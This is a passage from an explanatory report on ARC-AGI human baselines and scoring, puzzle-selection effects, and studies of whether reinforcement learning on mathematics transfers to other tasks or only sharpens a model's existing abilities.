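The third version had the largest human study. *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 participants and 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, all at a test centre in San Francisco. Players had one attempt at each game, no instructions and at most 30 minutes. Francois Chollet, replying to critics on the forum Hacker News, wrote that many of the testers were unemployed or underemployed, whereas PhD-level experts set the human baseline on many other benchmarks.

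*Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, released by the ARC Prize Foundation in April 2026, gives results for the 25 public games. Players finished every level in 145 of 342 plays (42%). All ten people who played r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35. In 15 of the games, fewer than half the players reached the end. The designers made the private games harder, so completion rates there may be lower.

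But many of the players who didn't finish came close. At least nine of the 14 people who tried bp35 got through seven or more of its nine levels. The 42% is therefore a better measure than the official 100% of how often people finished the games, but a poor measure of how much they learned about them.

People can learn the games without training, but the rules are seldom obvious. In a separate study, *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), Liu, Warrier and colleagues asked paid online participants to think aloud while playing the public games, with up to an hour for each. They analysed 144 completed runs by 64 people. Their data can't give a completion rate, because they left out unfinished runs and admitted only people who had beaten a practice game. These successful players needed about 950 actions per game on average. They made 1,002 recorded attempts that failed to achieve a goal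 or subgoal, and recovered from 916 of them. After first setting off one of a game's mechanisms, players took about 91 actions on average to recognise how it worked.

The recordings also suggest that players use more than Core Knowledge. In 37 of the 144 runs, people related something in the game to something they knew from outside it. One player took an object for a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, then dropped the idea when it didn't work. The games may not require such knowledge, but adults who have played video games bring it with them, so "untrained" means only that they hadn't practised these particular games.

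### What people score by the models' formula

ARC-AGI-3 scores an AI on each level by dividing the human baseline number of actions by the number the AI took, then squaring the result. An AI that takes 20 actions against a baseline of 10 scores 25%. On 14 April 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation changed the baseline from the second-best of ten first-time players to the median player among those who completed the level, or the slower of the two middle players if an even number completed it. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, according to *Workspace Optimization* (2026).

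The game score is an average of the level scores, with each level weighted by its number. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. In a game with five levels, the weights add up to 15, so an AI that finishes only the first four can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%, however efficiently it plays.

ARC Prize gave two reasons for the change. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could put the lowest action count out of reach, so a baseline close to the best run rewarded luck. And a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still scored below 100% for the game. ARC Prize said the change raised scores by only about half a percentage point, but that was large relative to models' scores at the time. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.25% at launch to 0.50% in the revised version of *ARC-AGI-3*.

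Under either rule, the person whose result counts as 100% is better than the average tester. Suppose ten people try a level and four finish it, in 10, 12, 20 and 30 actions. The baseline is 12 actions under the launch rule and 20 under the current one.

| Player | Score under the launch rule | Score under the current rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 actions | 100% | 115% |
| 12 actions | 100% | 115% |
| 20 actions | 36% | 100% |
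| 30 actions | 16% | 44% |
| Each of the six who didn't finish | 0% | 0% |
| **Average of all ten** | **25%** | **37%** |

The Foundation's release doesn't give an average human score of this kind, but its data can be used to calculate an upper limit for some games. Five of the public games had exactly ten plays, and the release lists the levels completed in each play. If every player had been efficient enough to earn the maximum score for each level they completed, the average across these five games would have been about 67%, ranging from 44% on ka59 to 100% on r11l. The true average is almost certainly lower, because the formula penalises extra actions.

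The forum user momom2 calls the contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", a term for analysing data in whatever way produces the desired result. The Foundation keeps only games that at least two people finish, then takes its baseline only from the players who succeeded. The complaint is fair about the human 100%, but it explains much less of the models' scores. The models of March 2026 would still have been far behind a human baseline of, say, 40%.

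By September the same scoring was hiding an AI model's lead over people. A model gets the maximum score for a level once it uses about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, and using even fewer doesn't raise the score. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra, in the Provider Adapter harness, needed fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels and about half as many on average.

### Children

Children have Core Knowledge by about the age of four, but that doesn't mean they can solve the ARC puzzles at that age, because knowing what an object is is different from working out how three rules about objects interact. Studies of children have used much easier material.

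*Do large language models solve ARC visual analogies like people do?* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and colleagues, 2024) offers the closest comparison. It compares children, adults and language models on KidsARC, a new set of child-friendly puzzles in the ARC style. Both children and adults did better than most of the models. When young children and models failed, both had often copied part of the puzzle.

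KidsARC has 17 items, each with a single example. *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2025) describes nine with grids of 3 by 3 cells and eight with grids of 5 by 5, whereas an ARC grid can have 900 cells. A solver in that paper, which uses hand-designed components instead of a language model, scored 57.7%. It had trouble inferring ideas such as "the object between the others" or "the majority colour" from one example. KidsARC is evidence that children can infer a rule from coloured grids, but not that they could solve ARC-AGI-2, where adults fail about four tasks in ten. Its model results are also out of date, since current models solve nearly all of the tasks in ARC-AGI-1, which has much larger grids.

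*KiVA* tested still younger children, aged three to five, along with adults and models that accept images. Its 4,300 items show everyday objects that change in colour, number or some other way. The test separates noticing what changed from working out how it changed. The aim was to cover basic visual analogies that young children can make but existing AI tests had left out.

Letter puzzles test transfer more directly. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?* gave children, adults and language models patterns to complete, such as "a b is to a c as j k is to what?", first in the Latin alphabet, then in the Greek alphabet and finally in a list of arbitrary symbols. Children and adults easily applied the rule to the unfamiliar symbols, but the language models didn't. Because the rule stayed the same throughout, the models' skill at it depended on the familiar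 alphabet.

Children don't beat models at every kind of analogy, though. In *Do large language models solve verbal analogies like children do?*, Johnson, ter Veen and colleagues tested eight language models on 872 Dutch word analogies of the type "horse is to stable as chicken is to what?", which 14,006 children aged seven to twelve had solved in an online learning environment. All eight models did at least as well as the children. Word analogies depend on vocabulary, which is plentiful in the models' training text. Together, the two studies suggest that familiarity with the material mattered at least as much as the abstract form of the problem.

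### Does the selection of puzzles create the gap?

The choice of which puzzles to keep in a test can by itself make people look far better than a model. For example, people might solve 900 of 1,000 candidate puzzles and a model 700, with no connection between the puzzles people fail and those the model fails.

| | Model solves | Model fails |
|---|---|---|
| **People solve** | 630 | 270 |
| **People fail** | 70 | 30 |

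If a designer keeps only the 270 puzzles in the top right cell, people score 100% on the test and the model scores 0%. Keeping only the 70 in the bottom left cell reverses the scores. In both cases, people's underlying ability is still 90% and the model's is still 70%.

This can happen only if the designer discards tasks because the model solved them. If the designer discards only the tasks that people fail, 900 puzzles remain and the model solves 630 of them, which is still 70%. So it matters whether the ARC designers used failure by AI to decide which tasks to keep.

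For ARC-AGI-1, the published accounts mention tests on people but no such filter. For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues say they required two human solvers, removed near-duplicates, balanced the private sets by human difficulty and had further people check the result. They don't list failure by AI as a requirement, but ARC Prize's launch announcement for ARC-AGI-2 says the Foundation also removed from the evaluation sets the tasks that entrants had solved in the original 2020 competition, because those tasks were susceptible to brute-force search. As in the imaginary example, this filter ruled out individual tasks that AI programs had solved. These were mostly search programs, so the filter lowers a language model's score only to the extent that both find the same tasks easy. AI's weaknesses also influenced the new puzzles, since Chollet and colleagues describe every version as designed to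 be "easy for humans, hard for AI".

ARC-AGI-3's designers used random play as the machine filter, generally rejecting a level if random key presses solved it more than once in 10,000 tries, with some leniency for introductory levels. This filter excludes games a machine can win by luck, but not games a capable model can win by reasoning. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the designers also released a preview in July 2025 and used early AI tests to "vet" their design choices. The paper doesn't list failure by a language model as a condition for keeping a game, but it doesn't make clear how far the early tests influenced the final set.

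Selection also affects which new versions of the series get made. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes each version as a response to limitations exposed by progress on the previous one. New versions therefore tend to appear once models do well on the old one, and to target something models still do badly. So models are likely to score low on a new version at launch, even if they are improving quickly in general.

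The designers don't deny this. They say the series is meant to measure the "residual gap" between AI and human-level general intelligence, and they argue that being able to build such tests is itself evidence of the gap. "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI," the team wrote when it released the preview, as quoted in The Decoder's *New ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows that humans still outperform LLMs*. If a system could learn everything people can, as efficiently as they can, nobody could assemble a large set of tasks that ordinary people can do and the system can't.

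This is a good argument against saying that a model already has human-level generality. It is much weaker evidence of how large the shortfall is, since the imaginary model above solved 70% of all the puzzles and a designer could still find 270 that it failed. The ARC-AGI-3 launch scores are stronger evidence of its size, because the designers don't appear to have picked games based on whether language models failed them. A model able to finish 70% of the games people can finish would have scored far above 1%, unless it played very inefficiently. But the designers did choose the format, an unexplained game that the player has to explore, and a weakness in that one format could lower a model's score on all 135 games.

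## Experiments that train on mathematics and test elsewhere

Four research groups have trained language models on mathematics and then tested them on other tasks. Reinforcement learning on mathematics usually improved performance in coding and science. It had mixed effects on medical, legal and financial questions, and almost no effect on grid puzzles in the one study that included them.

Huan and colleagues compared the two main training methods on the same mathematics problems. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (*Breaking Barriers*, 2025) trained a much smaller model and compared 18 released models with the models they were developed from. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, 2025) built GURU, a collection of 92,000 checkable problems from six fields. Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (*Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows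 Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, 2026) studied transfer only within mathematics and asked which kind of similarity between problems helps it most.

| Study | Size of the trained models | Mathematics training | Tests outside the training material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huan and colleagues | 14 billion parameters | 47,000 problems; RLVR or SFT | Code, science, planning, health care, conversation, following instructions |
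| Hu and colleagues | 1.5 billion, with a check at 3 billion | 40,000 problems; RLVR | Code, medicine, law, finance, checking claims against tables |
| Cheng and colleagues | 7 and 32 billion | 3,000 problems; RLVR | Code, science, logic (including ARC-AGI-1), simulation, tables |
| Goudarzi and colleagues | 4 to 8 billion | 180 or 450 worked solutions; SFT | Mathematics with another topic or another method |

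### From mathematics to code, science and medicine

Huan and colleagues started from Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model from Alibaba. The table gives its scores before training, after reinforcement learning, and after supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's long solutions.

| Test | Before | After RLVR | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0% | 55.7% | 52.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
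| MATH500 | 60.4% | 87.8% | 85.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9% | 33.8% | 25.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6% | 57.7% | 55.9% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 40.6% | 21.9% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| HeadQA (health-care exams) | 37.6% | 40.2% | 34.8% |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0% | 28.2% | 1.7% |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7% | 74.0% | 38.2% |
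| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7% | 40.7% | 2.3% |

The model trained by reinforcement learning improved on all twelve tests. It gained 15 points in science and 11 in programming, but under 3 on health-care exams and under 1 in following instructions.

Huan and colleagues condense such results into their Transferability Index, in which a relative gain is the change in score divided by the score before training:

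Transferability Index = (average relative gain in the group / average relative gain in mathematics) × 100

The reinforcement-learning model's average relative gain was 1.759 in mathematics and 0.516 on the last four tests in the table, which need little reasoning. The index for those four is therefore 0.516 / 1.759 × 100 = 29.3. Nearly nine tenths of the 0.516 comes from CoQA, where the score almost tripled from a low start. Without CoQA, the index would be about 5.

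The biggest gain outside mathematics was on ACPBench's planning questions, but much of it may come from learning to finish with a readable answer rather than from learning mathematics. The questions are multiple choice, and the base model scored 10.7%, which is lower than guessing would normally achieve, so it was probably often failing to answer in the expected form. Every model that Huan and colleagues trained on the mathematics problems, by either method, scored between 65% and 70%.

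Hu and colleagues also found that programming benefited more than professional knowledge. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 3.1 points in mathematics and improved on six of seven programming tests. On LiveCodeBench, for example, its score rose from 17.5% to 20.3%. On the knowledge tests, the model gained 2.0 points on questions about medical research and 1.0 on checking claims against tables, and it stayed level on legal questions. But it lost 2.8 points on medical exam questions and 7.3 on financial problems. Over all the tests outside mathematics, Hu and colleagues calculate a statistically significant loss of 1.8 points.

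Their comparison of released models supports the same conclusion. Models whose developers had used reinforcement learning on mathematics, code or both gained 11.1 points on average in mathematics and 5.8 in programming, but lost 0.3 on knowledge tests. This is weaker evidence, because the developers used different data and algorithms. Across all 18 models, the change outside the training field ranged from a loss of 28 points to a gain of 24.

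Hu and colleagues think transfer depends on how similar the reasoning is. Mathematics and code both proceed by fixed logical steps, whereas legal and medical questions require background knowledge and judgement. To check this, they had one AI model solve problems from each field and another label every step of the solutions, such as planning, set-up or calculation. They then compared how often each type of step occurred, using a measure that is 0 when the proportions are identical. Mathematics and code were 0.18 apart, mathematics and knowledge questions 0.29, and code and knowledge questions 0.69. This method measures the distance between tasks without relying on how they look. But 0.29 isn't much more than 0.18, so the measure can explain only part of the difference between how well mathematics transfers to code and to knowledge questions.

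Cheng and colleagues trained separate copies of their models on each of their six fields and tested every copy on all six. Mathematics, code and science each improved when the model had trained on one of the others. Hu and colleagues trained a copy of their model on knowledge questions, and it became significantly better at mathematics but worse at the knowledge tests. When practice on other subjects raises a mathematics score, the model is unlikely to have learned new mathematics. The training may instead have brought out ability the model already had. Whether this is how reinforcement learning works is a central dispute.

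The difficulty of the mathematics problems also affects transfer. Cheng and colleagues trained one copy of the 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems of all levels and another mainly on hard ones. The copy trained on hard problems scored higher on AIME 2024 (21.7% against 15.8%) but lower on HumanEval, a test of fairly easy programming (73.1% against 82.3%). On questions about tables, it did 3.0 points worse on one test and 3.5 points better on another. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that training aimed at olympiad problems may transfer less well to easy tasks than training on a broader mixture.

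### Why two studies reached opposite conclusions

Huan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning on mathematics generalises well to other fields, while Hu and colleagues conclude that its benefits are inconsistent and can vanish. Their results are more similar than these conclusions suggest. Both groups found gains in programming, and in both studies scores on medical questions changed by less than 3 points. Only Hu and colleagues tested financial problems, where they found a large loss, and only Huan and colleagues tested planning and conversation, where they found large gains.

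The starting models also differed. Huan and colleagues used a base model, which had a lot to learn about answering questions of any kind. Hu and colleagues used a model that had already been trained on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model. It solved 84.2% of MATH500 before their training began, compared with 60.4% for Huan and colleagues' model, so it gained only 3 points in mathematics, compared with 26. Since it learned less during the experiment, one would expect it to show less transfer.

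Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta, which gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 points outside it. Both gains were statistically significant. The transfer was positive, since the model improved at tasks it hadn't practised. Hu and colleagues take the result as further evidence that transfer is limited, because the gap between the two gains was still about 5 points.

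The choice of measure can change the sign of the result. Hu and colleagues weight each test by its number of questions, so one large test can outweigh several small ones, whereas Huan and colleagues' index gives more weight to tests with low starting scores. The results below apply different measures to the scores that Hu and colleagues published for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Measure of change outside mathematics | Result |
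|---|---|
| Change in points, weighted by number of questions | −1.8 |
| Change in points, every test counted equally | +0.5 |
| Transferability Index, all other fields together | about +82 |

The last figure leaves out one programming test because the model started at zero, which makes its relative gain undefined. The figure also depends heavily on Codeforces, a set of contest problems on which the model improved from 2.4% to 3.4%, and falls to about 22 without it. When calculated separately, the index is clearly positive for programming and clearly negative for knowledge questions. These separate results are more informative than any of the three totals.

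### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Huan and colleagues' SFT model learned mathematics almost as well as their reinforcement-learning model, scoring 52.0% against 55.7% on AIME 2024. It did much worse outside mathematics. Its programming score fell by 8 points, and its scores also fell on all four tests that need little reasoning. On HaluEval, which tests whether models can tell facts from inventions, it scored 2.3%, far below what guessing should achieve. A model that had only forgotten some facts would score higher, so this one had probably stopped answering in the form that the test required.

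Huan and colleagues asked each model to write a resignation email, then checked where the base model would have ranked each token of the response. Only 14 tokens had changed rank in the reinforcement-learning model's response, compared with 158 for the model trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), including many instances of "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm". This suggests that the SFT model had picked up a habit of long deliberation from the mathematics solutions it was trained on and applied it to an email.

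Their comparison of more than 20 open models shows a similar but less clear difference. On tests that need little reasoning, all nine SFT models with a listed index had a negative value, ranging from −3 to −166, while five of the six reinforcement-learning models had a positive one. But seven of the nine SFT models started from versions already trained on conversation and instructions, so they had more to lose. All six reinforcement-learning models started from base models. On other kinds of reasoning, such as programming and science, the two groups overlapped, and eight of the nine SFT models improved. So SFT on reasoning problems doesn't prevent transfer in general, and its clearest harm is on tasks that need little reasoning.

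Huan and colleagues also measured how much training changed each model's internal representations, the long lists of numbers that encode its input at each layer. They reduced these lists to two dimensions, averaged the positions over all layers and calculated the distance between the averages before and after training. The distances have no meaningful units, but they can be compared within a column.

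| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 |
| SFT on long solutions | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 |
| SFT on solutions without long deliberation | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 |

Reinforcement learning also changed the model's choice of words less than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) did. One measure of this change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two models' probabilities for the next token are identical. The divergence from the base model was 0.084 on MATH500 and 0.019 on IFEval for the reinforcement-learning model, and 0.372 and 0.283 for the SFT model trained on solutions without long deliberation. The tokens that this SFT model chose had moved an average of about 11 places in the base model's ranking, compared with 1 place for the reinforcement-learning model.

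Huan and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning transfers better because it changes the model less. Most of their measurements fit this, and the penalty that GRPO normally applies for drifting from a reference copy can't explain the small changes, because they had switched it off. But their learning rate, which scales the size of each update, was 50 times higher for SFT, so some of the difference may come from that. On tasks that need little reasoning, reinforcement learning and SFT on long solutions moved the model almost equally far (36.9 and 38.2), yet reinforcement learning raised the scores and SFT lowered them sharply, so the direction of the change must matter as well as its size.

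### When a shared method matters more than a shared topic

Within mathematics, Goudarzi and colleagues separated similarity of topic, such as probability, from similarity of solution method, two things that usually occur together. One of their two methods was finding an invariant, a quantity that stays the same through every allowed move. The other was double counting, which means counting the same collection in two ways and comparing the results. They combined each method with each of two topics to make four sets of 500 problems.

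| | Probability | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|
| **Invariant** | Test set | Training set A: same method, different topic |
| **Double counting** | Training set B: same topic, different method | Not used in this round |

The researchers trained one copy of a model on 450 worked solutions from set A and another on 450 from set B, then tested both on the set at the top left. They repeated this with each of the four sets as the test set. In a second, smaller design, they combined number theory and geometry with two other methods: counting the unwanted cases and subtracting them from the total (the complement), and the pigeonhole principle (if there are more objects than boxes, some box holds at least two).

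Five models, four test sets and two designs gave 40 comparisons, each averaged over three training runs. The copy trained on the same method scored higher in all 40, by an average of 10.8 points in the first design and 14.3 in the second. The results aren't independent, because all five models were tested on the same sets, but the pattern is very consistent.

Rotating the test set guards against the possibility that one set simply provides better training material. In the second design, the same-method copy led by an average of 24.7 points on pigeonhole problems but only 3.7 on complement problems. If the pigeonhole solutions were better training material for any test, they would help the same-method copy on pigeonhole tests and the other copy on complement tests. Let m be the points added by a shared method and d the points added by better material. If the two effects simply add up, then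 m + d = 24.7 and m − d = 3.7, so the better material would add 10.5 points and the shared method would still add 14.2.

Training on the same topic with a different method lowered Qwen3-4B's scores by an average of 6.3 points in the first design and 11.7 in the second. Qwen3-4B was the only one of the five models that solved a fair number of the problems before training, between 27% and 66% depending on the set. The other four started at or near zero and improved somewhat with either kind of training, probably in part because they learned to give an answer that a program could mark.

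Similar wording doesn't explain the result, because the same-topic problems resembled the test problems more closely by both measures that Goudarzi and colleagues used. But the researchers compared only the problem statements. Two pigeonhole solutions on different topics may follow the same steps and end with the same calculation, which a model could copy without understanding the principle more broadly. An AI model wrote all the problems, and the researchers kept only those whose solutions clearly used the intended method. The effect may be smaller for contest problems, which often mix methods.

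If the finding extends beyond mathematics, the colours and grids in puzzles wouldn't necessarily prevent transfer by themselves. Mathematics training might then help only with puzzles that share its methods, such as eliminating hypotheses. This is a conjecture, because Goudarzi and colleagues tested only mathematics, using SFT.

### Grid puzzles and other unfamiliar tasks

Only Cheng and colleagues tested their models on ARC puzzles, and they used only ARC-AGI-1. They report "marginal to negligible" gains on these puzzles from training on any field except logic, whose training data included ARC puzzles. Performance on simulation (predicting what a program does without running it) and on questions about tables also improved mainly through training on the same kind of task. Several of the researchers work at MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi. In its article *What reinforcement learning can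 teach language models about reasoning* (2025), Cheng says that training on mathematics brought no improvement in logic.

The other three studies include no test resembling ARC, so their gains in programming or science aren't evidence that training on mathematics helps a model infer a rule from coloured grids. None of the four studies tested models on ARC-AGI-2 or the games of ARC-AGI-3.

Cheng and colleagues also compared their final model, trained on all six fields, with two models that other groups had trained mainly on mathematics. All three started from the same 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5.

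| Test | GURU-32B: six fields | Open-Reasoner-Zero: mathematics | SimpleRL: mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 86.0% | 89.8% | 89.6% |
| GPQA (science) | 50.6% | 55.7% | 46.5% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 90.9% | 84.3% | 81.3% |
| HiTab (tables) | 82.0% | 63.3% | 69.0% |
| CodeI/O (simulation) | 12.6% | 3.8% | 9.8% |
| Zebra puzzles (logic) | 45.2% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 7.6% | 2.3% | 5.3% |

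The mathematics models were slightly better at mathematics and competitive in science, but far behind on zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from a list of clues who owns what and lives where. This gap is surprising because deduction from clues is close to mathematics, but the table probably exaggerates how much worse the models were at logic. They scored around 1%, even though the scoring gives partial credit and a random arrangement would normally put some items in the right place. This suggests that they often gave no complete or readable answer.

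The table can't show whether mathematics training helped on ARC-AGI-1, because it doesn't include Qwen2.5's scores before training. But a model can be better than another at mathematics and worse at grid puzzles. Open-Reasoner-Zero solved 47.5% of AIME 2024, compared with 34.9% for GURU-32B, but it solved less than a third as many grid puzzles as GURU-32B. SimpleRL's grid score was much closer to GURU-32B's, even though GURU-32B had been trained on ARC puzzles.

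Cheng and colleagues suggest that the pattern reflects how much of each field the base model saw in pretraining. Internet text contains plenty of mathematics, code and science, so a base model may already have abilities in these fields that almost any reinforcement learning can bring out. It contains much less of the other three fields, so the model has to learn them from direct practice. The MBZUAI article goes further and describes reasoning as a collection of separate skills instead of one transferable ability. This is too strong as a general conclusion, because mathematics, code and science improved one another in the same experiments.

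Cheng and colleagues didn't measure what Qwen2.5's training text contained, so coverage is only one possible explanation. They also found that difficulty mattered. AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench belong to familiar fields, but training on other fields raised scores on them much less than on easier tests. ARC-AGI-1 was both unfamiliar and among the hardest tests for these models, so the experiment doesn't show whether unfamiliarity or difficulty limited transfer.

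Very low scores can also hide improvement. The 7-billion-parameter version of SimpleRL solved 0.5% of the 400 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, or about two, and the corresponding Open-Reasoner-Zero model solved none. A puzzle counts as solved only if every cell is right, so a model could have become noticeably better at finding rules without solving any more puzzles.

Frontier systems are far larger than the models in these experiments, and the evidence on whether the results would hold for them is limited and inconsistent. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the 32-billion-parameter model followed the same overall pattern as the smaller one, but training on other fields also helped it a little with tables. Hu and colleagues found no sign that larger models generalise better, though some of the pairs they compared also differed in other ways, including the base model.

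Researchers would learn more by taking a model that already solves perhaps a third of ARC-AGI-1 and training it on mathematics alone. Its score would show a moderate gain or loss in puzzle-solving, which the score of a model that solves two puzzles in 400 does not.

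## What reinforcement learning changes in a model

Hu and colleagues found that practice on knowledge questions improved a model's mathematics, which suggests that training can bring out ability a model already has. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) ever does more than this. Some think it only makes a model more likely to give right answers that it could already give occasionally. Others think it can also build abilities that the base model lacked.

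If RLVR only sharpens existing abilities, mathematics training can improve puzzle-solving only where the base model already has some chance of success. Suppose a base model finds the rule of a certain grid puzzle once in 200 attempts. If mathematics training raises this to one attempt in two, skill has transferred, even though the model learned nothing new about grids. But sharpening cannot help if the base model never finds the rule, because nothing in its training text resembles the reasoning required.

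### Pass@k

The usual measure in this dispute is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Checking a single batch of k answers gives a noisy result. Researchers therefore sample a larger number n, count the c correct answers, and work out how often a random selection of k of them would include a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If one of ten answers is correct and k is 5, there are 252 possible selections, and 126 of them leave out the correct answer. Pass@5 is therefore 1 − 126/252 = 0.5. The score for a benchmark is the average pass@k over its problems.

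A trained model can score higher than its base model at k = 1 but lower at large k. On a test with two problems, for example, the base model might solve the first in 20% of attempts and the second in 2%. After training, the model might solve the first in 80% of attempts and never solve the second.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 40% |
| 10 | 54% | 50% |
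| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who asks only once. But the base model can solve both problems and the trained model only one, and with nine or more attempts the base model scores higher. Researchers call the share of problems a model can solve in many attempts its coverage.

### Evidence that training narrows coverage

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave the first prominent account of this pattern, which DeepSeek's researchers had noticed earlier on a smaller scale. Yue's team compared models from the Qwen and Llama families before and after RLVR, on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the untrained ones generally overtook them as k grew. In one experiment, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 contest problems and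 tested it on those problems and 821 new ones.

| Training steps | Practised problems, pass@1 | Practised problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the new problems, accuracy nearly tripled while coverage fell by about 43 problems. In a separate check, one base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

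The narrowing is less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, all six gave slightly higher pass@256 on MATH500 than the base model's 96.2%. Some of their evidence that the trained model's reasoning already existed in the base model is also limited. They found the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, but checked this on only two problems.

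Yue and colleagues found a different pattern for distillation, which is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a stronger model's solutions. The distilled model did better than its base model at both small and large k, so they concluded that a teacher's solutions can introduce reasoning that the student lacked. They applied their conclusion about RLVR only to current methods, and suggested that better exploration or training over many turns might overcome the limit.

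Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, found a similar imbalance. After RLVR, more questions went from having verified solutions to having none than the reverse. Some questions did gain a first verified solution, so the dispute is partly about how to interpret these exceptions.

### Lucky answers

Guessing can also raise pass@k scores. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would get about 64% of the problems right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Base models guess better than that because they can rule out implausible numbers.

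In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an answer only if its reasoning was also correct. By this stricter measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model did better than its base model at every number of attempts per problem up to 1,024. Another AI model judged the reasoning, with some manual checks.

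Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read the base model's reasoning on 25 very hard but solvable problems from GSM8K, a set of school word problems. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. On the AIME 2024 contest, they found at least one for five of the six problems they could judge. These checks show that the base model's successes weren't all luck, but they cover too few contest problems to outweigh Wen and colleagues' result.

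Wen and colleagues also explain why training that checks only the final answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's answers use sound reasoning and are correct 90% of the time, while the rest use unsound reasoning and are correct 10% of the time. The mean reward is then 0.26. In GRPO, sound answers get an average advantage of +1.46 and unsound ones −0.36, so training favours sound reasoning even though some lucky guesses also earn a reward. This argument applies only if the model already produces some sound answers. It explains how a model becomes more reliable, but not whether it can learn reasoning it never produced before.

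### Solutions the base model didn't find

The most direct evidence of a new ability comes from puzzles based on Manufactoria, a game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) kept the game's mechanics but used new puzzles and a newly invented programming language, so the training text could not have contained solutions in that language. On one family of puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

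Ordinary RLVR failed here because GRPO has nothing to reinforce when every answer is wrong. The researchers first gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed, then switched to all-or-nothing rewards. For about 450 more steps, the model fully solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%. The model could build on early programs that passed some test cases, but it still learned to produce complete solutions that had never appeared in 128 attempts.

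Longer training may also get models past the limit. Sun and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 study which found that prolonged reinforcement learning widened coverage on tasks where the base model did badly, including two-dimensional puzzles made of letters. *KARL* (2026) reports a similar gain for models that work over many turns. After training, the models solved questions they had never solved before and scored higher however many attempts they were allowed.

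Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR can build complex abilities by improving the simple steps within them. Suppose a solution takes ten independent steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time. The whole solution succeeds about once in 170,000 attempts, so even pass@1024 would be under 1%. If training raises each step to 90%, the solution succeeds 35% of the time. Training has only improved steps the model could already sometimes do, but for practical purposes the model has a new ability.

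Experiments have given different results on how readily models learn to combine steps. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown, a game of making a target number from a set of given numbers. The models then solved larger puzzles and used arrangements of operations that they hadn't practised. In *Select and Improve* (2026), by contrast, RLVR extended short chains of calculations to longer ones only if the model had seen some chained examples during SFT, and mastering the separate calculations wasn't enough.

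Researchers can draw opposite conclusions from the same measurements. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tracked a 1-billion-parameter model through RLVR training and found that pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They take the high coverage as proof that the model already had the knowledge, whereas *KARL* treats a rise at large k as evidence of new ability. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls its evidence for sharpening "decisive", but the fall in pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633 on 30 problems is a difference of one problem.

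### Wider and narrower coverage from the same training

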